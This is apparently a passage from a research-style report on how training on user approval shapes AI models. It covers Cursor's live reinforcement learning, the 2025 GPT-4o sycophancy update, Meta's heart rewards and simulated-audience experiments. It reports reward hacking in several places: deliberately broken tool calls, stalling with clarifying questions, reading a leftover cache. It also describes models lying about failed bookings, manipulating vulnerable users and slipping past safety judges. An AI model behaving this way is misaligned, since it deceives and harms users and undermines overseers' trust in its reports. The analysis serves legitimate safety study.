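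Some agents may have seen their scores anyway, because their owners told them to look or because their own posts came up in the feed. It is less clear whether they would still have the score in context when they wrote again. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no lasting memory between sessions. Wilson and colleagues, who used a version of OpenClaw from April, report that the software keeps one session open for each agent and summarizes older content when the context window fills up. A summary might well keep a hostile reply but omit a post's upvote count.

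Votes may have had no effect on many Moltbook agents because the votes weren't in their context. The absence of adaptation therefore doesn't mean that a model would ignore votes if software added them to its context, as the garden centre's software does with likes.

### People behind the accounts

Upvotes could also affect an agent's posts through its owner, who can see a post doing well and tell the agent to write another like it. In the data, this would look the same as the agent itself responding to approval.

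In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect such interventions from the timing of posts. An agent that acts on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner's prompts would come at irregular times. For each account, Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the mean interval. A result below 0.5 counted as a sign of autonomy, and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% above 1.0.

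Ning Li then traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including talk of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, to the first agents that posted about them. Three of those agents had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify, so none was clearly autonomous. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, gave the method some support. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

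Automated agents can also post at irregular intervals. A script that publishes 50 posts in a minute and then stops for a day has very uneven timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their data and found 99 of them irregular. They took this as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in bursts with typical gaps of less than four minutes. The evidence on the viral posts is therefore better for ruling out clear cases of autonomy than for showing that a person wrote or requested each post.

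That is still a serious problem for the question of reward, because owners have most reason to notice and imitate the most upvoted posts. If owners intervened more after a post succeeded, MoltNet would record a change in the agent's writing that came from a person's reaction to the upvotes.

### What random votes would settle

No published study appears to have assigned votes at random to Moltbook agents and then followed what they wrote. The experiment would resemble the one in which Muchnik and colleagues gave random comments an upvote, except that the outcome would be the author's later posts instead of other people's votes. Researchers would upvote a random half of a set of new posts and measure how closely each author's next posts resembled the selected one:

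effect of the vote = mean similarity after an upvote − mean similarity without one

Posts would get the vote at random, so the two groups would be similar in introductions, minting, account age and owners' habits. None of these could then explain a difference between the groups, unless the vote itself prompted owners to step in.

Such an experiment could be small if MoltNet's result is right. By a standard rule, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two equal groups requires about 16σ²/δ² members in each, where σ is the standard deviation. On the fourth day of MoltNet's week-long comparison, similarity to the profile had a standard deviation of 0.176 across agents. If posts vary by a similar amount, about 63 agents per group would be enough to detect a drop of 0.089 caused by upvotes. A drop of 0.02 would require about 1,240 per group.

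Related experiments have tested slightly different questions. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) varied signs of popularity in a simulated network to study how agents engage with other accounts' messages. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to people or bots. Some awards came with praise for the recipient's logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, while others were presented as lottery prizes. The awards encouraged direct communication between users, but the researchers saw signs that people may resist simple attempts to steer their behaviour.

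The lottery condition would be especially useful with agents. Recipients get the same award and attention in every condition, but a random draw implies no judgement of the work. If agents repeated a post equally often after praise and after a lottery win, attention would be enough to explain the change. If they repeated it more often after praise, the approval itself would matter.

If researchers ran the experiment with their own agents, as Wilson and colleagues did, they could make sure that no owner stepped in and record whether each agent had read its score. They could also let half of the agents edit their persona file, SOUL.md, with other forms of memory switched off for all of them. If only the agents that could edit it still wrote differently after the votes had left their context, the file would probably be the reason the effect lasted.

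## Products that retrain on live user behaviour

Many agents on Moltbook probably never saw the votes on their posts. When a company retrains a model on its users' reactions, the reactions change the model even if it never sees them, because training software uses them to update the weights. The next person to open the product gets the updated model.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and Composer is a coding agent that the company behind it trained. A programmer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrained Composer on the behaviour of the people using it. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) The cycle has five steps:

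1. Cursor releases the current version of the model, and the editor records how users respond.
2. Software turns these interactions, billions of tokens per cycle, into rewards.
3. The training procedure updates the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark of coding tasks, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

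One cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say that a programmer's computer is fairly easy to simulate but that the programmer is not, and a model trained with a poor imitation of a user may learn the wrong things. Training on live use removes that source of error.

The short cycle also has a mathematical reason. Cursor had earlier used a method called the policy gradient to train Tab, its code-completion tool. In its basic form, the method changes the weights M in the direction

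average of r × ∇ log π(a | s; M)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the model took, and r is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a | s; M) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The average is correct only if the actions came from the model being updated. After each update, the old data come from a slightly different model, so the company has to release the updated model to collect new data.

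Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The post reporting these results gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which alone may have prevented some complaints. Because part of Composer's reward came from its edits, the rise in surviving edits is better evidence that training increased the behaviour it targeted than that the code improved.

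### When doing nothing earns more

The Tab model has to decide whether to show a suggestion at all, since a wrong one distracts the programmer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

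expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance brings an average reward of 0.15. At a 10% chance, the average is −0.15, so the model gets more reward by making no suggestion. The tool's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

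Tab's engineers chose to make silence worth zero. Composer's engineers twice created a similar option by accident.

The first case involved tool calls, the instructions by which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training would favour them whether or not they were.

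Suppose that success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the chance of success is q. A real attempt then has an average reward of 2q − 1. A broken call scores 0, because its example is discarded and does not change the weights. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.4, so a broken call scores better. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, they would then score −1, and a real attempt would be better on any task the model had some chance of completing.

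The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward, which the post doesn't explain, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

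A shop that trained its agent on star ratings could make the same mistake by leaving out conversations that the agent had handed over to a human employee. The agent could then learn to hand over every customer who seemed likely to leave one star.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage between the user's action and the reward can contain a mistake, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, which in effect reports the exploit as a bug. The argument depends on a condition they state: "If our reward truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model.

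Their own examples only partly support this. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the software discarded those examples, so the dislike had no effect on training. The engineers discovered that the model was asking too many clarifying questions by watching the editing rate, and the post doesn't mention complaints. Cheating can also be exposed outside live use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a simulated task in which the model was asked to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught this with automated monitoring tools, without any users.

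A programmer is less likely to notice a security flaw than a broken call or an unwanted question, because code with a flaw may still run well. If the programmer keeps the edit, a reward based on surviving edits counts it as a success.

How much this matters depends on how often users notice. Suppose a shortcut always looks finished but contains a fault, and users notice the fault with probability v. With the same rewards of +1 and −1, the shortcut is worth 1 − 2v on average, while a careful attempt that succeeds with probability q is worth 2q − 1. The shortcut earns more whenever

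v < 1 − q

If careful attempts succeed 80% of the time, training favours the shortcut as long as users catch fewer than one fault in five. Cursor's argument is therefore weaker for faults that fewer users notice. The 20% of careful attempts that fail are also on the hard tasks, where a programmer may be least able to check the result.

Quick feedback can miss hidden faults. At the time of the post, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete outcome. That should help with visible failures, but it also means that one approving reaction will cover many more steps that the user never looked at.

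### From Cursor to Grok Build

Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had acquired it, and at the end of November the editor was renamed Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the harness now also runs SpaceX's command-line coding tool, whose users can also choose models from Anthropic and Google.

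It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. The announcement of Composer 2.5 describes training on written hints and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, but doesn't mention live rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, says that that model's training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents had worked in Cursor. Learning to predict these traces wouldn't by itself favour the actions that users liked, but it could if the developers selected or weighted the traces by users' reactions. The announcement doesn't say that they did. For a later model, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* emphasizes reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours.

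The March account is therefore good evidence of how a company trained a popular agent on live user behaviour, but not of how Grok Build's current models learn.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early users had not exposed this problem.

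OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

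Changes to training that pass separate tests can fail in combination. In an invented example, the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. One change to the training adds 0.12 in favour of flattery, so the honest reply still leads by 0.08. A second change, tested without the first, also adds 0.12 and leaves the same lead. With both in place, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 and training begins to make flattery more likely, even though the primary reward is unchanged.

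OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, and its account doesn't isolate thumbs-up clicks as the cause of the model's flattery, although the episode is often told that way. OpenAI also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

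Before release, the update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

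After completing the release on Friday, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This partly supports Cursor's view, since feedback from real users contributed to the discovery. But the A/B test also involved real users, and their reactions had counted in favour of the release. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of feedback changed its decision. Written complaints from people who found the flattery unsettling would have given it information that a count of clicks did not. Scale may also have mattered, because a small test can miss the conversations in which agreeable answers do the most harm.

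### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's experiment with heart emojis shows more clearly what approval does as a reward, because the researchers changed only its weight. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether users would give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction, and used its predictions as one of a chatbot's rewards. Users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so the researchers trained the predictor on a million examples in which one in ten had a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts and tested them on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

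| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline (95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 37%), and the moderate version earned 9.7% more (under 1% to about 19%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent. The real uncertainty is likely larger, because one person can send many prompts and some people probably give hearts much more freely than others.

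A pattern in the training data led the model to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

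But goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. "Bye" appeared in about two more replies per hundred from the aggressive version than from the baseline. If those replies were twice as likely to get a heart, they would raise the total by about 2%, leaving most of the 28% increase unexplained. Han and colleagues point to tone. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

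The helpfulness score comes from another model, trained on expert judgements, so the 16% drop means that experts would probably have liked the cheerful replies less. The score doesn't measure whether the replies were better or worse for users. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The heart predictor tended to give low scores to refusals, even when refusing was right, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

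The heart predictor worked well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave. It also correctly predicted that the two new versions would get more hearts. A company can therefore predict approval accurately, raise it in a live test and still get a model that says goodbye to people who have just arrived. Han's team discovered the repeated farewells by reading replies, because the heart count only went up and so didn't reveal the problem.

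They preferred the moderate version, which showed no obvious repetition. Its share of replies containing "bye" had still nearly tripled.

### Short-term ratings and long-term satisfaction

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the ChatGPT update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collected and used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its longer account a few days later described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI also promised changes to its release testing, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. These statements date from spring 2025, and its training methods may have changed since.

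People click thumbs-up before they know how the advice turned out, and giving more weight to the long term would address that weakness. But Meta's results show why the change may be difficult. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they were associated with longer-term use. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a new user's reactions on the first day, the odds that the person would still be using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

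Such a correlation doesn't mean that a model that collects more hearts will keep more users. People who already enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back. If so, a model could earn extra hearts with cheerful goodbyes without making anyone more likely to return. The researchers could have trained directly on whether people returned, but they caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies. If someone comes back after two weeks and 200 messages, it is hard to know which message led them to return.

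Return visits are also an imperfect measure of whether a product helps its users, since a lonely person may return every day to an AI companion that leaves them worse off. Satisfaction measured months later would have a similar flaw. Users who still hold a false belief after a chatbot endorsed it, as most did in Sharma's study, might well report being satisfied.

### Learning from the user's next message

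Cursor and Meta gathered reactions from very large numbers of people before changing a model. OpenClaw-RL, a research system that Wang and colleagues built for the open-source agent OpenClaw, can update a model after collecting 16 samples. It gets both its scores and its corrections from what the user says next, so it doesn't need feedback buttons.

The evaluative signal is a score for the agent's last action. A separate model rates the action several times based on the user's reply, and training makes the whole response more or less likely according to the majority rating.

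The directive signal takes more steps. Suppose the user complains that the agent edited a file without opening it, and the same model turns the complaint into a hint, "check the file before editing". The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the agent's model would have been to choose each word. For a possible next token v, the directive signal starts from the difference

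Δ = log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt)

If the model gave "edit" a probability of 60% and "read" 10% without the hint, and 20% and 50% with it, Δ would be about −1.1 for "edit" and 1.6 for "read". Training would then make "read" more likely and "edit" less likely at that point, so next time the model would behave more as if it had received the hint. In the personal-agent experiments, the system limits Δ to between −1 and 1, because a badly worded hint can produce extreme values that destabilize training. It also generates several hints and selects the one that changes the model's set of most likely words the least.

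The system combines the two kinds of training with equal weight. Wang and colleagues tested it with simulated users who didn't state their preferences in their first message. They counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied those preferences three times in a row. When three users shared a model, the combined method needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two systems that stored memories instead of changing the model's weights needed 14.5 and 14.9.

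With a separate model for each user, the advantage over memory almost disappeared, at 15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both memory systems. On these results, a person with a private agent might have little reason to prefer retraining, especially since a stored note is easier to find and delete than a change to the weights. Memory does take up space in the context window, which Wang and colleagues count as a disadvantage. All these figures are averages over five runs with a small model, and the simulated users were far more consistent than people are.

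Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5. If the agent called a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to act as it would have with the reminder. A hint like that contains a fact about the software, and the model can learn from it without anyone approving of its response.

Hints from users also contain wishes, and a wish that is extracted accurately may still be a bad one to satisfy. One of Wang's simulated users was a student who wanted the agent to do homework that didn't look AI-written, which in practice meant no bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. Another was a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and counted any response of at least 100 tokens as detailed enough. The third, a teacher, wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" In the shared condition, one model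 learned to satisfy all three. It could succeed by disguising the homework, grading it at length and praising the student, and the reward didn't include the teacher's interest in knowing who had done the work.

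## Experiments that train models on audience approval

The student and teachers in Wang's tests were simulated, and so were the users in two experiments on how far training for approval can change a model's behaviour. Such experiments would be hard to justify with real people, because researchers would have to keep releasing versions of the model that might, for example, encourage someone to stop taking their medicine. Simulated users avoid that problem, but they may not approve of the same things as real users.

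The earlier experiment, from 2024, used models that are small by today's standards. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further only on simulated ratings.

### From ratings to training examples

The training ran in a loop:

1. The current model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users, each from a new starting situation.
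2. Another language model, which has a description of what the user likes, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
4. Training makes the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.
5. The updated model starts again at step 1, until the ratings stop rising.

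The rating in step 2 is an average over the rating model's probabilities:

R = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

If the rating model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, R is 7.4. Small differences in R can decide which conversations reach the top sixteenth. Training always has a top sixteenth to reinforce, even when all the replies are about equally good.

Many preference-tuning methods need two replies to the same message, with one marked as better. Williams and colleagues instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, because companies usually collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on single replies. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

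### What the model learned

The experiment had four settings, with about 128,000 starting situations in all. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | No mention of errors, although the booking tool always failed | To report a booking that didn't exist, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
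| Advice | A user in a good mood after doing something risky | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with extreme views, including support for violence |

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, though it already agreed with users too readily about politics and gave some bad advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one booking conversation, the model told a user it had booked a restaurant table for their anniversary, even though the reservation system was down. In the advice setting, a transplant patient was thinking of skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the model told them to "trust your gut".

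Some of these results were nearly built into the experiment. In the therapy setting, the rating model's instructions could state that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, so a chatbot that learned to do so was learning what the researchers had specified. The booking result is more informative because the rating model was told only that the user disliked errors and long, repetitive replies, and the chatbot learned to lie during training. The chatbot's own instructions did make lying easier to learn, since they included the fact that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. But they also prohibited giving ticket details without a successful tool call.

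The habits also spread between settings. A model trained only on the advice conversations learned to lie consistently about bookings.

Williams and colleagues then asked a model from the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, according to the user's notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, and the model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In rare cases, the model wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerability. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it can't establish whether the model was pursuing approval.

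### When 2% of users are gameable

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some, called "gameable" users, approved of harmful validation, and the rest approved when the chatbot steered them away from harm. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, like those a memory feature might save. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

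Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% appropriately. One example used two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The model told the version who believed its advice was infallible to shout more often, and praised the independent version for recognizing the harm he was causing.

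A simple calculation shows why a small share need not protect anyone. Let p be the chance that a user with certain notes is gameable. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by u if the user is gameable and lowers it by v if not. Training favours the harmful reply when

p·u > (1 − p)·v

If the notes identify gameable users almost perfectly, p is close to 1 for those users, however rare they are. If the notes don't help identify them, p is 0.02 for everyone, and u would have to be more than 49 times v. Williams and colleagues also suggest that the number of examples from gameable users matters more than their share, which fits Hillel's finding about poisoned votes.

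The model can also identify gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up test, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users faster than before. It was less accurate when users began with identical messages and it had to tell them apart by their next reply. In that test, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were 20% of conversations with the others.

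These follow-up tests used populations in which half the users were gameable. If the model separated people equally well when only 2% were gameable, about 7% of those it treated harmfully would be gameable, and u would have to be 13 times v for the behaviour to gain more reward than it lost. The 2% result therefore depends on clear clues about who is gameable. A chatbot with a long record of someone's conversations may well have such clues, but the experiment doesn't measure how often.

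### Tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. One sycophancy test measures how far a hint from the user changes the accuracy of answers to quiz questions. The other measures whether feedback on a piece of work depends on what the user says about it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to finish a sentence is toxic. The conference version gives these scores, where higher is worse:

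| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The booking model, which had learned to lie to customers, scored exactly the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The tests did show signs of a problem in the politics model and in the therapy model whose users were all gameable, so a careful developer might have investigated those two.

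None of the tests involved a failed booking or notes about a dependent user, so they didn't create the situations in which these models misbehaved. When a reader suggested adding such notes to the test prompts, the researchers replied that they expected much worse scores but had not yet tried it.

### Safety data and vetoes

Adding examples of safe behaviour to each round of training reduced the harm slightly in some settings, but did little overall, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, the model trained this way scored better than the original model on all three tests but behaved just as harmfully, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the problem was solved.

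The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a cut-off at 2. In another version, they counted vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the more promising ones didn't add up when they were combined.

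The judge was good at recognizing harm in therapy and politics. Late in training it vetoed almost 100% of the therapy conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. Suppose replies range from 0, for no encouragement, to 5, for open encouragement, and the judge removes everything above 2. Among the remaining replies, those at 2 get better ratings than those at 1, so training moves the model towards more encouragement. The next batch contains more replies at 3 and 4. The judge removes those too, but the model is never penalized for a discarded conversation, just as Composer once wasn't penalized for broken tool calls. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if, among the harmless ones, slightly worse replies consistently earn higher ratings. A developer could at least have seen from the rising share of vetoes that something was wrong.

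In the booking setting, the judge missed much of the harm, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It stopped the model from claiming false bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all. One user who wanted a film festival pass had wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk from the week before the paper's release, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each behaviour is gone.

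### Competing for customers, votes and likes

The audience in the other experiment chose between two texts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

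For each source, the model wrote two texts, reasoning privately before each one. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who commented on both texts and chose one. Their personas came from a dataset that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou used two ways of training on these reactions. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the text that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. It then trains the model to make the winner more likely by minimizing

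L₁ = −log π(winner | source)

averaged over all sources. The text-feedback method also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people said about the two texts:

L₂ = L₁ − Σ log π(commentᵢ | source, both texts)

Comments may include reasons for a choice, such as a dull opening or a persuasive price, whereas the choice itself shows only which text won. The researchers hoped that learning to predict such comments would also improve the model's writing.

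El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new sources per task and had GPT-4o check each text for harms. In the table, a gain of 5 points means the audience chose the trained model's text 55% of the time. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Harm | Model | Texts with the harm before | After training | Relative change | Gain in points |
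|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | +57.1%, +39.6% | 0.08, 0.52 |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% | +5.7%, +14.0% | 6.26, 5.93 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | +22.3%, +26.8% | 2.41, 3.04 |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% | +26.2%, +26.2% | 4.16, 4.87 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% | +12.5%, +11.9% | 2.41, 3.04 |
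| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% | +6.2%, +8.5% | 4.16, 4.87 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | +139.2%, +188.6% | 5.44, 7.51 |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% | −14.7%, −28.9% | 2.82, 2.43 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | +5.6%, +16.3% | 5.44, 7.51 |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% | +26.5%, +39.8% | 2.82, 2.43 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. On the same task, Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57, while its posts became more popular.

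The abstract makes the trade-off between gains and harms look neater than the results do. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the rise came from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. The social media figures all come from one trained model, Qwen with text feedback.

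### What the harm figures measure

"Disinformation" here means any quantitative claim that isn't explicitly in the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The check would also count a figure that the model had correctly worked out from the article, and it would miss a false claim without a number. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back", which may be unwelcome but aren't necessarily false. When people checked 20 texts for each harm, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. That is reasonable accuracy, but these harms are so rare that if GPT-4o wrongly flagged even a small share of the harmless texts, those errors could account for many of the flagged texts.

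El and Zou repeated all their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The gains in popularity remained. Misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but the average change in election disinformation was zero, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Disinformation on social media rose by 9.2% on average, although it still rose by 77.4% for Qwen trained with text feedback. El and Zou suggest that populist language and exaggerated marketing appeal to most people, while some other harms may depend on an audience with particular beliefs and experiences.

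It is also doubtful that the harms caused the gain in approval. Qwen's text-feedback training added invented numbers to about 3% of its posts. Even if this had raised each of those posts' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, it would account for only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, and the invented numbers may have been a by-product of a livelier style. That would still be a problem for anyone who trained a model this way, but it would be a different problem from a model that wins by deceiving people.

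### The human check

El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. They showed paid participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 participants. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the model's 5.9-point gain in the simulation.

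The statistical test assumes the 925 choices are independent, but each person judged many pairs and many people judged each pair, so the true uncertainty is larger than El and Zou report. The result is still decent evidence that training on a simulated audience can make sales text more appealing to people.

The participants' choices are hardly evidence about harm. At the trained model's rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. Participants also chose between descriptions without buying anything, so they couldn't discover a false claim, such as that a watch case was made of silicone, and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more than a simulated audience and penalize false claims, which could reduce the harm.

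### What simulated audiences can establish

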